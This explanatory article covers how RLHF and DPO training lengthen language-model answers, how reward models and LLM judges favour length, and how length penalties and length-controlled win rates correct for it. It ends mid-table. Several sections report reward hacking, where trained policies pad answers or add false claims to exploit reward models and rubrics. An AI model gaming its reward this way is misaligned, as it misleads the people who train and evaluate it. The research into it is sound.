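# Length control in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and why it does not carry over directly to direct preference optimisation

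## How does RLHF work, and how is answer length measured against quality?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. ChatGPT was trained partly with this method. Models trained this way are known to write longer answers, often without writing better ones. Methods for correcting this are called length control. Some penalise the model for length, some correct the reward model, and some divide the training objective by the number of tokens, the word-pieces in which a language model reads and writes. Most of them act on the reward model or the training loop around it, so they are hard to apply to direct preference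 optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative that has no separate reward model.

### The three stages

RLHF starts from a model already trained to predict the next token on a large body of text. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on prompts paired with good answers so that it follows instructions. The policy is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, and it starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. A second, frozen copy serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

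In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a person marks the better one. The preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ form a preference pair. A reward model learns from these pairs to give any single answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score, $r(x,y)$. In *ODIN* (2024), a paper on reward models and length, the reward model is a copy of the fine-tuned model with one added layer that turns its internal representation of the whole text into the score.

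People supply comparisons and the reward model has to supply scores, so something must connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training minimises the loss

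$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

which is small when preferred answers score well above rejected ones.

The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding five points to the score of every answer to one prompt changes no predicted probability, so the data determine the scores only up to a constant for each prompt, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself. The data do determine how far one answer scores above another answer to the same prompt. If annotators lean towards longer answers, those differences will include that bias.

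The third stage is reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, this would push the policy towards whatever odd text happens to score highest, so the standard objective includes a charge for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

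The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers to prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The second is the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's answers, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities.

This problem has an exact solution. For any one prompt, the objective equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*] + \beta \log Z(x)$, where

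$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Because $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy and a divergence is never negative, the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimal policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by the exponential of reward over $\beta$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A constant added to all scores for one prompt cancels in the rescaling, but a length bias does not, and the exponential magnifies it. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, and the reward model scores the longer one half a point higher for its length alone. The optimal policy then writes the longer answer 1.6 times as often as the shorter with $\beta = 1$, and 148 times as often with $\beta = 0.1$.

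Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ directly, because the sum runs over every possible answer, so training has to approach the optimum by sampling. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) are the two algorithms that matter here. Both sample answers, score them, and compare each score with what one would have expected. The difference is the advantage, $\hat{A}$: answers with a positive advantage become more likely, the others less so. PPO gets its expectation from a value network, an extra model that learns to predict the score. GRPO does without one. It samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the yardstick, usually dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. To keep any one step small, PPO maximises

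$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)\big],$$

where $\rho$ is the answer's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. Once a good answer has become more than a fraction $\epsilon$ likelier, pushing it further earns nothing. GRPO uses the same kind of clipping.

### Reward hacking, and why length is the easy case

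The reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgement. It is trained on a limited set of answers, while the policy can produce answers unlike any of them, which are called out of distribution. Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns high scores by exploiting the reward model's flaws without getting better at what people wanted. Detecting it requires a better measure of quality than the reward model, and usually there is none. Some researchers build an artificial one. They treat one reward model as the truth, use it to label the preference pairs, train a second reward model on those labels, and then check how a policy trained against the second scores under the first.

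Length can be measured directly by counting tokens. The count tends to rise when reward hacking sets in, so *ODIN* uses average answer length as its indicator of reward hacking. This indicator is crude, since an answer may be longer because it is more complete. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) separates gains in reward that come from length from those that do not. It sorts answers from before and after reinforcement learning into bands 20 tokens wide and compares average scores within each band. Little of a gain within the bands is due to length, while nearly all of a gain that appears only because answers have moved into longer bands is. The method shows where the extra reward came from, but it cannot show whether the answers are better for readers, because it relies on the same reward whose accuracy is in doubt.

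### Win rates and biased judges

Researchers mostly measure quality by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to a baseline's. The judge is usually another language model, because human judges are slow and expensive. AlpacaEval, for years the standard benchmark for this, has 805 instructions. In its second version, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the baseline answers and also acts as judge, giving for each instruction a probability that the new model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate, and a model compared with itself gets 50%. *ODIN* uses a variant called the win score, which subtracts losses from wins, divides by the number of prompts, multiplies by 100 and adds 50, so parity is again 50.

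These judges also have a length bias. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, cite an earlier result in which the win rates of 13-billion-parameter models correlated at 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in their answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that the bias is easy to exploit by changing only a line in the prompt of the GPT-4 Turbo baseline. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise. If the reward model and the judge share a length bias, a policy that has only learned to pad its answers will look improved.

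Dubois and colleagues corrected for this with a regression. They wanted to know what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long, and they fitted a formula that predicts the judge's verdict on model $m$ against baseline $b$ from three terms:

$$q = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b \;+\; \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m) - \mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\mathrm{std}}\right) \;+\; (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

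The first term is the gap in overall strength between the two models. The second covers length, where $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the two answers, "std" is the standard deviation of their length differences, and $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how much a length difference affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens out, so the tenth extra paragraph counts for less than the first. The third term allows for instructions that are harder or easier for the baseline. Setting the length term to zero after the fit and averaging the predictions over all instructions gives the length-controlled win rate. For example, suppose two models are equally strong, $\phi$ is 0.8, and one model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the other's. The formula predicts a raw win rate of about 65% for the model with longer answers and a length-controlled win rate of 50%.

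On the prompt test, the correction largely worked. The baseline's win rate had ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on the prompt, and the correction narrowed this to 41.9–51.6%. For Mixtral, an open model, the range shrank from 13.7–24.6% to 23.0–23.7%. An older GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. Open models trained with RLHF fell furthest in the rankings. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). A developer could still have gamed the correction by shortening a model's answers to questions it handles badly, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues closed this loophole with a mild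 penalty on $\phi$, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first.

AlpacaEval's length correction can still go wrong. It estimates the effect of length by comparing prompts on which a model wrote more than the baseline with prompts on which it wrote less. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) objects that AlpacaEval never checks whether a model has produced both longer and shorter answers. If my invented wordy model's answers are always longer than the baseline's by the same amount, the effect of length can't be separated from the model's strength using its own data.

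### Plotting score against length

Another approach plots the judge's scores against answer length without correcting them. *ODIN* trained the same method many times with different settings, such as the KL strength and the clipping range, and plotted each resulting policy as a point, with average answer length on one axis and win score on the other. The upper edge of these points is the Pareto front, which consists of the runs that no other run outscores with equally long or shorter answers. One method is better than another if its front is higher at the same length. The judge is still as biased, but the bias favours neither method much when their answers are equally long. Park and colleagues draw similar plots, with 256 sampled answers per model and 90% confidence intervals.

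Comparing fronts takes more compute, because a front requires many training runs and a win rate requires only one. Average length can also hide differences between policies, for example if one writes longer answers to hard questions and another writes answers of similar length to every question. Even so, comparing fronts is the more demanding of the two tests, because it doesn't rely on a fitted estimate of what length is worth.

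### The measurements in 2026

AlpacaEval's official leaderboard last changed on 27 December 2024 and covers none of the frontier models of 2026, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary page from the vendor Klu. Its method is still in use. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a January paper on a DPO variant, reports both raw and length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates, and *TokenRatio* (2026) fits its own logistic regression to estimate the win rate at zero length difference. Arena-Hard-v2, a newer benchmark, has a built-in length correction that, according to *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), reuses the same verdicts and changes only how they are added up.

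Whether newer judges still need correcting is unsettled. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models, some from the spring of 2026, on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with expert human verdicts. The correlation between length difference and the judge's choice was below 0.011 for every judge. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, got a different result with five of the same judges. Soumik showed them pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the right verdict was a tie. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter was +0.44 for Llama 3.3, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

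In ordinary pairs, the answers differ in quality as well as length, and the difference in quality may hide a length bias that appears when content is held constant. Soumik's design is closer to what "length bias" means, but it rests on only 50 pairs, and Norman and colleagues warn against extending their finding beyond the single set of judging instructions they used. It is therefore safer to test the particular judge for both length bias and formatting bias. Four of Soumik's five judges favoured text with markdown headings and lists over plain prose with the same content, by margins of 0.40 to 0.76.

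Human voters show the same tendency, and Arena, as Chatbot Arena is now called, corrects for it. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced the correction, called style control, in 2024. It adds style to the Bradley-Terry model from which the site computes its ratings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma^{\top} z\big), \qquad z_f = \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

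Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' strengths, each $f$ is a count (tokens, headers, bold passages, list items), and $\gamma$ holds the weights the regression learns for them. Dividing by the sum makes 20 extra tokens matter a good deal between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but hardly at all between answers of 500 and 520. Length had the largest weight by far. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most frontier models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

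Style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, and Arena's *FAQ* still describes the ranking this way. Style control does not apply to every Arena leaderboard, however. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the web search leaderboard went back to plain Bradley-Terry ratings in August 2025 because style affects votes differently there. It also records that a leaderboard for agents, opened in June 2026, ranks models on behaviour such as retries and file downloads as well as votes.

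In an autumn 2026 experiment reported in *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026), ten AI agents each trained the same base model into an assistant, and people voted on the results. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. NVIDIA's own version of the model led the best of the ten by 21 points on the plain ratings, but by only 1 point with style control. After a second round of training, one model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its style-controlled deficit against NVIDIA's version shrank from 207 points to 35. The deficit may have shrunk because 61 tokens were too few to answer people's questions, or because the regression under-corrects for so large a change in length, and the votes alone are not enough to tell which.

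Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, met the same difficulty in 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works like Arena. After controlling for formatting, each extra standard deviation of length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning. Adjusting for length, formatting and language together moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. However, they found no sign that the adjusted ranking measured ability better when they compared both rankings with outside benchmarks. Longer answers can be more complete, in which case adjusting for length removes credit for real quality along with the bias. The researchers recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

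## Why do models trained with RLHF write longer answers?

RLHF lengthens answers mainly because reward models give longer answers higher scores. They learn this from human comparisons, in which people prefer the longer answer somewhat more often. This is well supported, but it is less clear how far the higher scores are a mistake, since a longer answer may contain more of what the reader wanted.

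### Early reports

OpenAI encountered this problem in one of the first large RLHF projects. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. To limit the effect of length, they kept only posts whose human-written summaries were 24–48 tokens long, but the models still wrote longer summaries than people had. They then corrected for length with a regression much like AlpacaEval's, fitted to their human comparisons. This lowered the larger model's win rate against the human-written summaries by about five points, to roughly 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over a model of the same size trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

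The same project tested the reward model for length bias directly. Labellers made small edits that improved existing summaries, then other people and the reward model compared each edited summary with the original. When the edit lengthened the summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher 89% of the time, and people chose it equally often. When the edit shortened the summary, people chose it 76% of the time and the reward model only 66% (the paper's main text gives 63%). So this reward model favoured longer summaries more than people did. In about 42% of cases, it also scored a post's title higher when the title appeared twice, although the repetition adds no information. A smaller reward model did so only 15% of the time.

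When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT, it said the model was "often excessively verbose" and gave two causes. Its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and training had suffered from over-optimisation, in which a policy's reward keeps rising after its answers have stopped improving. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) also found that a reward model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data tended to give higher scores to longer answers, in a sample of 4,000 from a fine-tuned model. The paper describes length as a confounder that lets a reward model predict many of the annotators' choices without learning much about what makes an answer helpful.

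### How much of the gain in reward comes from length?

Singhal and colleagues made the most thorough diagnosis. They trained Llama models of 7 billion parameters with PPO on three datasets whose preference labels come from very different places:

- WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons, made by people, of long answers to general questions.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, with upvotes deciding which answer counts as preferred.
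- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies written by a language model, which received different instructions for the preferred and the rejected reply (for example, to be unhelpful).

The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

The reward rose too, and the 20-token bands described in the previous section show how much of the rise came from length. The non-length reward gain is the average gain within the bands, weighted by the number of answers in each:

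$$\mathrm{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\mathrm{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\mathrm{SFT}}\right)$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers from both models in band $b$, $N$ is the total across all bands, and the two $\bar r_b$ are the average rewards in that band after PPO and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone. Suppose training raises the average reward by 1 point, but answers of any given length score only 0.1 points higher than before. The non-length gain is then 0.1, and the other 0.9 comes from a shift towards longer answers, which already scored higher.

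On WebGPT, the non-length gain was 0.02 out of a total gain of 0.82, or 2%. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

The WebGPT figure is less exact than it looks, because PPO had lengthened the answers so much that few length bands held answers from both models. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the runs with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the WebGPT answers closer to their original length. The non-length share was then 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack. Stack's share may be high partly because the fine-tuned model's answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

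The non-length gain can also understate how much of the reward was for better content, and more data would not fix this. If a policy learns to give a second reason for its conclusion, and this lengthens its answer from 100 tokens to 150, the answer moves to a longer band. Any extra reward typical of that band is then attributed to length, even if the second reason earned it.

### Rewarding length alone

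Singhal and colleagues next removed the reward model and trained with PPO on a formula that takes only the number of tokens into account:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when an answer is exactly $L$ tokens long, with $L$ set to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Further runs used the same reward without a KL penalty. A baseline without reinforcement learning sampled eight answers from the fine-tuned model and kept the longest. A panel of simulated annotators built from OpenAI models compared each result with the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives the average length and the win rate.

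| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 100 tokens, 50% | 203 tokens, 50% | 59 tokens, 50% |
| PPO, learned reward model | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
| PPO, length only | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| PPO, length only, no KL penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
| Longest of eight answers | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

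Rewarding length alone worked about as well as using the learned reward model. On WebGPT, the length-only policy achieved this with half as many tokens. With 500 prompts, a win rate can vary by around two points either way by chance, so differences of one or two points mean little.

On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest-of-eight baseline produced longer answers than the length-only policy, but they did no better with the simulated annotators than the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers. This is evidence that the annotators do not simply favour long answers, so training for length must have changed what the policy wrote as well as how much it wrote.

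Without a KL penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD were longer still, but most of the improvement disappeared. Singhal and colleagues hypothesise that the KL penalty discourages repetitive filler, which is very unlikely under the reference model, and so pushes a policy that has to write longer answers towards fuller descriptions. They did not test this directly.

On Stack, by contrast, all four methods produced answers of about 250 tokens and win rates of 57–59%, so longer answers, or the judges' preference for them, are enough to explain the result. This is odd, because Stack is the dataset where more than half of the reward gain was unrelated to length. That gain within the length bands did not show up in the win rate.

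By this measure, reward models trained on many thousands of preference pairs had no detectable advantage over counting tokens. No people judged the two policies, so people might still have preferred one of them.

### From a mild imbalance to a strong correlation

The preference data are only slightly biased towards longer answers. A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the labels 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD, compared with 50% for guessing. The reward models were much more biased. Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation between score and length across eight answers to the same prompt. On average it was 0.55 on Stack, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.72 on WebGPT, the dataset with the weakest bias towards length.

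A small length bonus can produce a strong correlation, because correlation measures how consistently the score follows length, not how large the bonus is. A reward model that could learn only which answer in each WebGPT pair is longer would minimise its loss by giving the longer answer a 55.7% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry formula. That requires a score gap of $\log(0.557/0.443)$, or about 0.23 points. Because nothing else affects the score, even this small bonus means that the longer answer always scores higher. Reinforcement learning then magnifies the effect of the bonus. At the KL strength of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, the optimal policy from the previous section would write the longer of two otherwise equal answers $e^{0.23/0.04}$, or about 300, times as often as the shorter one.

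Real reward models learn more than the length rule, though not much more on WebGPT, where the reward model predicted 61.5% of held-out preferences and the length rule predicted 55.7%. Reward models predicted 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD. Larger reward models, with 13 billion parameters, were only slightly more accurate.

To find out what the reward models had learned, Singhal and colleagues trained them for five epochs (passes through the data). For each preference pair, they averaged the margin, $r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$, measured after each epoch from the second onwards. A large positive margin means that the reward model gives the preferred response, $y_w$, a much higher reward than the rejected one, $y_l$, and a large negative margin means the reverse. Most margins stayed close to zero, so the reward models had barely learned most of the pairs.

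They then grouped the pairs by margin and checked how often the preferred answer was the longer one. The share rose steadily with the margin. When the reward model scored the preferred answer much higher, that answer was usually the longer one. When it scored the rejected answer much higher, the rejected answer was usually longer. If a reward model scores most pairs about equally and produces large margins mainly where it can use length to choose, its scores will track length closely, even if length decides few of the labels. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, which also had the smallest non-length reward gain.

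Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer wins, dominates training. Consistent with this, the same pattern came back when they removed the pairs with margins near zero and trained on the rest. On RLCD, the correlation also persisted after they tried to balance the data by length.

Singhal and colleagues' evidence points to the reward model as the cause of the growth in length, which earlier researchers had mostly attributed to PPO itself. They trained another reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data, where a short refusal is often the safest answer. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO did not lengthen the answers. DPO, which does not use PPO, still produced longer answers on all three of the original datasets. Changes to PPO, such as the stronger KL penalty, reduced the growth in most cases but did not stop it.

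*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) tested the link more directly by changing how the reward depended on length. The reward came from a frozen critic, a network that scores the policy's answers, and this critic favoured short ones. Four training runs used different strengths of length correction, from none to full. Answers became 35% shorter with no correction, 4% shorter and 13% longer at the two intermediate strengths, and 34% longer with the full correction. Answer length changed in whichever direction the reward favoured, and the paper attributes both the shortening and the lengthening to exploitation of the reward, since answers were not more correct simply for being shorter or longer.

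### Are current reward models still biased?

The models in these experiments are old, and developers have since tried to remove length bias from reward models' training data. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them recent and near the top of RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. They used school mathematics problems, where an answer can be longer without being any more or less correct. Each problem came with a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a wordy correct answer (477 words). A reward model with no length bias should score the concise and wordy correct answers above the incorrect one equally often.

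All five failed this test, but in different directions. The oldest, built on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually scored the wordy correct answer above the incorrect one. Several of the newer ones instead penalised wordiness so heavily that they scored some short incorrect answers above long correct ones. Fein and colleagues think efforts to remove length bias from these models' training data went too far.

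Yet scores still rise with length in some of the same models. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between score and length was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 for a Skywork reward model that led the benchmark's leaderboard at the time. These figures pool answers to many prompts, whose scores are not on a common scale. Prompts that call for long answers may have higher scores for all their answers, even if the model does not favour longer answers to the same prompt.

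Comparing answers to the same prompt avoids this problem and is closer to what matters in training, which changes a policy's answers but not its prompts. With 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, Fein and colleagues found an average absolute correlation of 0.10 across the five reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.32 for the same models on AlpacaEval when the prompts are pooled. Singhal and colleagues' correlations of 0.55–0.72 also compared answers to the same prompt, so the bias appears to have become much weaker. However, their prompts and answers were different from Fein and colleagues', and an average over five reward models can hide one with a strong bias.

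Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against the Skywork reward model, without a length penalty. Its average answer grew from 192 to 204 tokens, or about 6%, whereas Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT answers more than doubled in length. Part of the difference may be that Lamparth and colleagues started with a finished assistant model, whose earlier training may already have lengthened its answers.

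Answers still grow much longer when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A language model called a verifier checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), answers grew to about 4,900 tokens, from about 1,900 on legal questions and 2,400 on financial ones. This happened with every verifier, though the runs lacked an effective KL penalty. The paper does not establish whether the extra text is useful elaboration or exploitation of the reward.

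### Are the longer answers better?

Some longer answers are clearly better. Singhal and colleagues print examples from WebGPT, including a multiple-choice question about which mixture a magnet can separate. Before PPO, the model answered "paper cups and plastic cups" without explanation. Afterwards it correctly chose the iron and aluminium nails and explained why. In another example, the answer became several times as long but probably no more useful. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the model originally gave one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, it added safety concerns, personal choice and medical conditions, and concluded that it is mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

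Stiennon and colleagues' human ratings also suggest that extra length can be useful. They applied their Reddit models to news articles, and people rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The larger RLHF model's summaries averaged only 175 characters, and each additional 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.87 points higher. For the reference summaries, which averaged 314 characters, the corresponding increase was 0.14. Ratings of how much important information a summary covered closely tracked ratings of overall quality, so a very short summary would plausibly gain more from another sentence.

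If better answers tend to be longer, even an unbiased judge's scores will correlate with length. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), for example, six judge models graded answers against a rubric. For each judge, the typical correlation between length and score within a question was between 0.60 and 0.74, as high as in Singhal and colleagues' reward models. But one of the two models that wrote the answers wrote 2.3 times as much as the other, and their average scores were almost the same, at 0.868 and 0.875. The judges were giving credit for the criteria an answer covered, and within a question, the answers that covered more criteria were usually longer.

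A correlation of 0.72 between reward and length does not, on its own, show that a reward model is biased. Singhal and colleagues found stronger evidence in the model's confident errors, where people had chosen the shorter answer but the model scored the longer one much higher. These errors are not conclusive either, because preference labels are noisy and some of the mistakes may be the annotators'. Stiennon and colleagues' shortened summaries are cleaner evidence, because the edits were meant to improve the summaries and a separate group of people judged the results.

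A longer answer might score higher because it is more complete, because annotators prefer longer answers whatever the content, or because the reward model exaggerates that preference. Singhal and colleagues' experiments cannot separate the first two explanations, because the labels record only which answer won, and the simulated annotators that judged the trained policies may share the preference for length. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimates the effect of length on scores by having models answer at different levels of verbosity, but this doesn't separate the two explanations either, because a model that writes more usually adds content too.

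Longer answers can also contain both more useful content and more padding. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on medical questions, using rubrics and a strong verifier. Its answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Three frontier models then compared the answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

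The rubrics are a plausible explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Adding material was therefore the easiest way to earn more reward, and some of the added claims were false. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational because they did not retrain with different rubric weights. Their judges were also language models.

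## What does a length penalty do, and how well does it work?

A length penalty lowers an answer's reward for every token it contains. It needs no new preference data and works with any reward model, which makes it the most direct remedy for a reward model that favours long answers. When training succeeds, the penalty usually shortens answers. But it penalises useful detail as much as padding, and in some experiments training failed altogether. Developers also have to tune its strength for the reward model, KL penalty and stage of training.

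### A charge for every token

The basic form, which *ODIN* tested, subtracts a fixed amount per token:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,L(y)$$

Here $L(y)$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\alpha$ is the charge for each one. The KL penalty stays as it was. Putting $r'$ into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha\,L(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

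The penalty adds a third factor, which multiplies an answer's weight by $e^{-\alpha/\beta}$ for each token. With $\alpha = 0.005$ and $\beta = 0.5$, each extra token reduces the weight by about 1%, and 100 extra tokens reduce it by 63%.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, which the reference model writes equally often. One has 100 tokens and a reward of 1.0, and the other has 200 tokens and a reward of 1.5. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy behaves as follows:

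| $\alpha$ | Short answer's penalised reward | Long answer's penalised reward | Probability of the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 73% |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 27% |

The two penalised rewards are equal when $\alpha$ is the extra reward divided by the extra tokens:

$$\alpha_{\text{even}} = \frac{r_{\text{long}} - r_{\text{short}}}{L_{\text{long}} - L_{\text{short}}} = \frac{0.5}{100} = 0.005$$

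At this break-even point, the policy writes the two answers in the same proportion as the reference model does. Changing $\beta$ doesn't move the break-even point, but it does change how much a small error in $\alpha$ matters. If $\alpha$ is 10% too high, the long answer's probability is 48% with $\beta = 0.5$, but only 22% with $\beta = 0.04$, the strength that Singhal and colleagues used.

Now suppose that two prompts each have a pair of answers with these same lengths and rewards. For the first prompt, the long answer repeats itself, and its extra half point is a bonus for length. The second prompt asks about taking two medicines together, and the long answer earns its extra half point by including a warning that the reader needs. The right $\alpha$ is at least 0.005 for the first prompt and 0 for the second. But the penalised reward depends only on score and length, which are the same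 for both prompts, so any $\alpha$ has the same effect on both. An $\alpha$ of 0.01 trains the policy to drop the warning as well as the repetition.

A single $\alpha$ would be enough if the reward model gave the same bonus for every token of every answer. With a bonus of 0.005 per token, the answer with the warning would have scored 2.0 before the penalty and would still lead by half a point after it. In real reward models, the bonus varies. Some recent models even score wordy answers too low, as the previous section described, and a penalty makes that error worse.

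### Singhal and colleagues' tests

Singhal and colleagues tied the size of the penalty to the spread of the rewards:

$$R' = R + \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{N}\right)\sigma$$

Here $\sigma$ is a moving average of the standard deviation of rewards in a batch. The reward is unchanged for an answer of $N$ tokens and falls by $\sigma$ for an answer twice as long. Adding the same $\sigma$ to every answer's reward does not change the optimal policy, so the formula is equivalent to a penalty of $\alpha = \sigma/N$ per token. $N$ was set close to the average answer length before reinforcement learning: 100 tokens for WebGPT, 200 for Stack and 50 for RLCD.

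Reward models score on different scales, and using $\sigma$ corrects for this. *ODIN*'s PPO runs used values of $\alpha$ from 0.00005 to 0.001. Lamparth and colleagues used 0.04 and 0.08 with a different reward model, which is at least 40 times as large. A value of $\alpha$ that works in one project is therefore a poor guide to what will work in another.

Singhal and colleagues compared the penalty with three other changes to PPO:

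- They used the stronger KL penalty from the previous section (0.12 instead of 0.04). Larger values kept training from converging.
- They left out of training any answer more than 24 tokens longer than $N$, and put a random answer from the same batch in its place.
- They rescaled the rewards by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation.

The table gives the average length and the win rate against standard PPO. A win rate below 50% means that the simulated annotators preferred standard PPO.

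| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 100 tokens, 42% | 203 tokens, 42% | 59 tokens, 37% |
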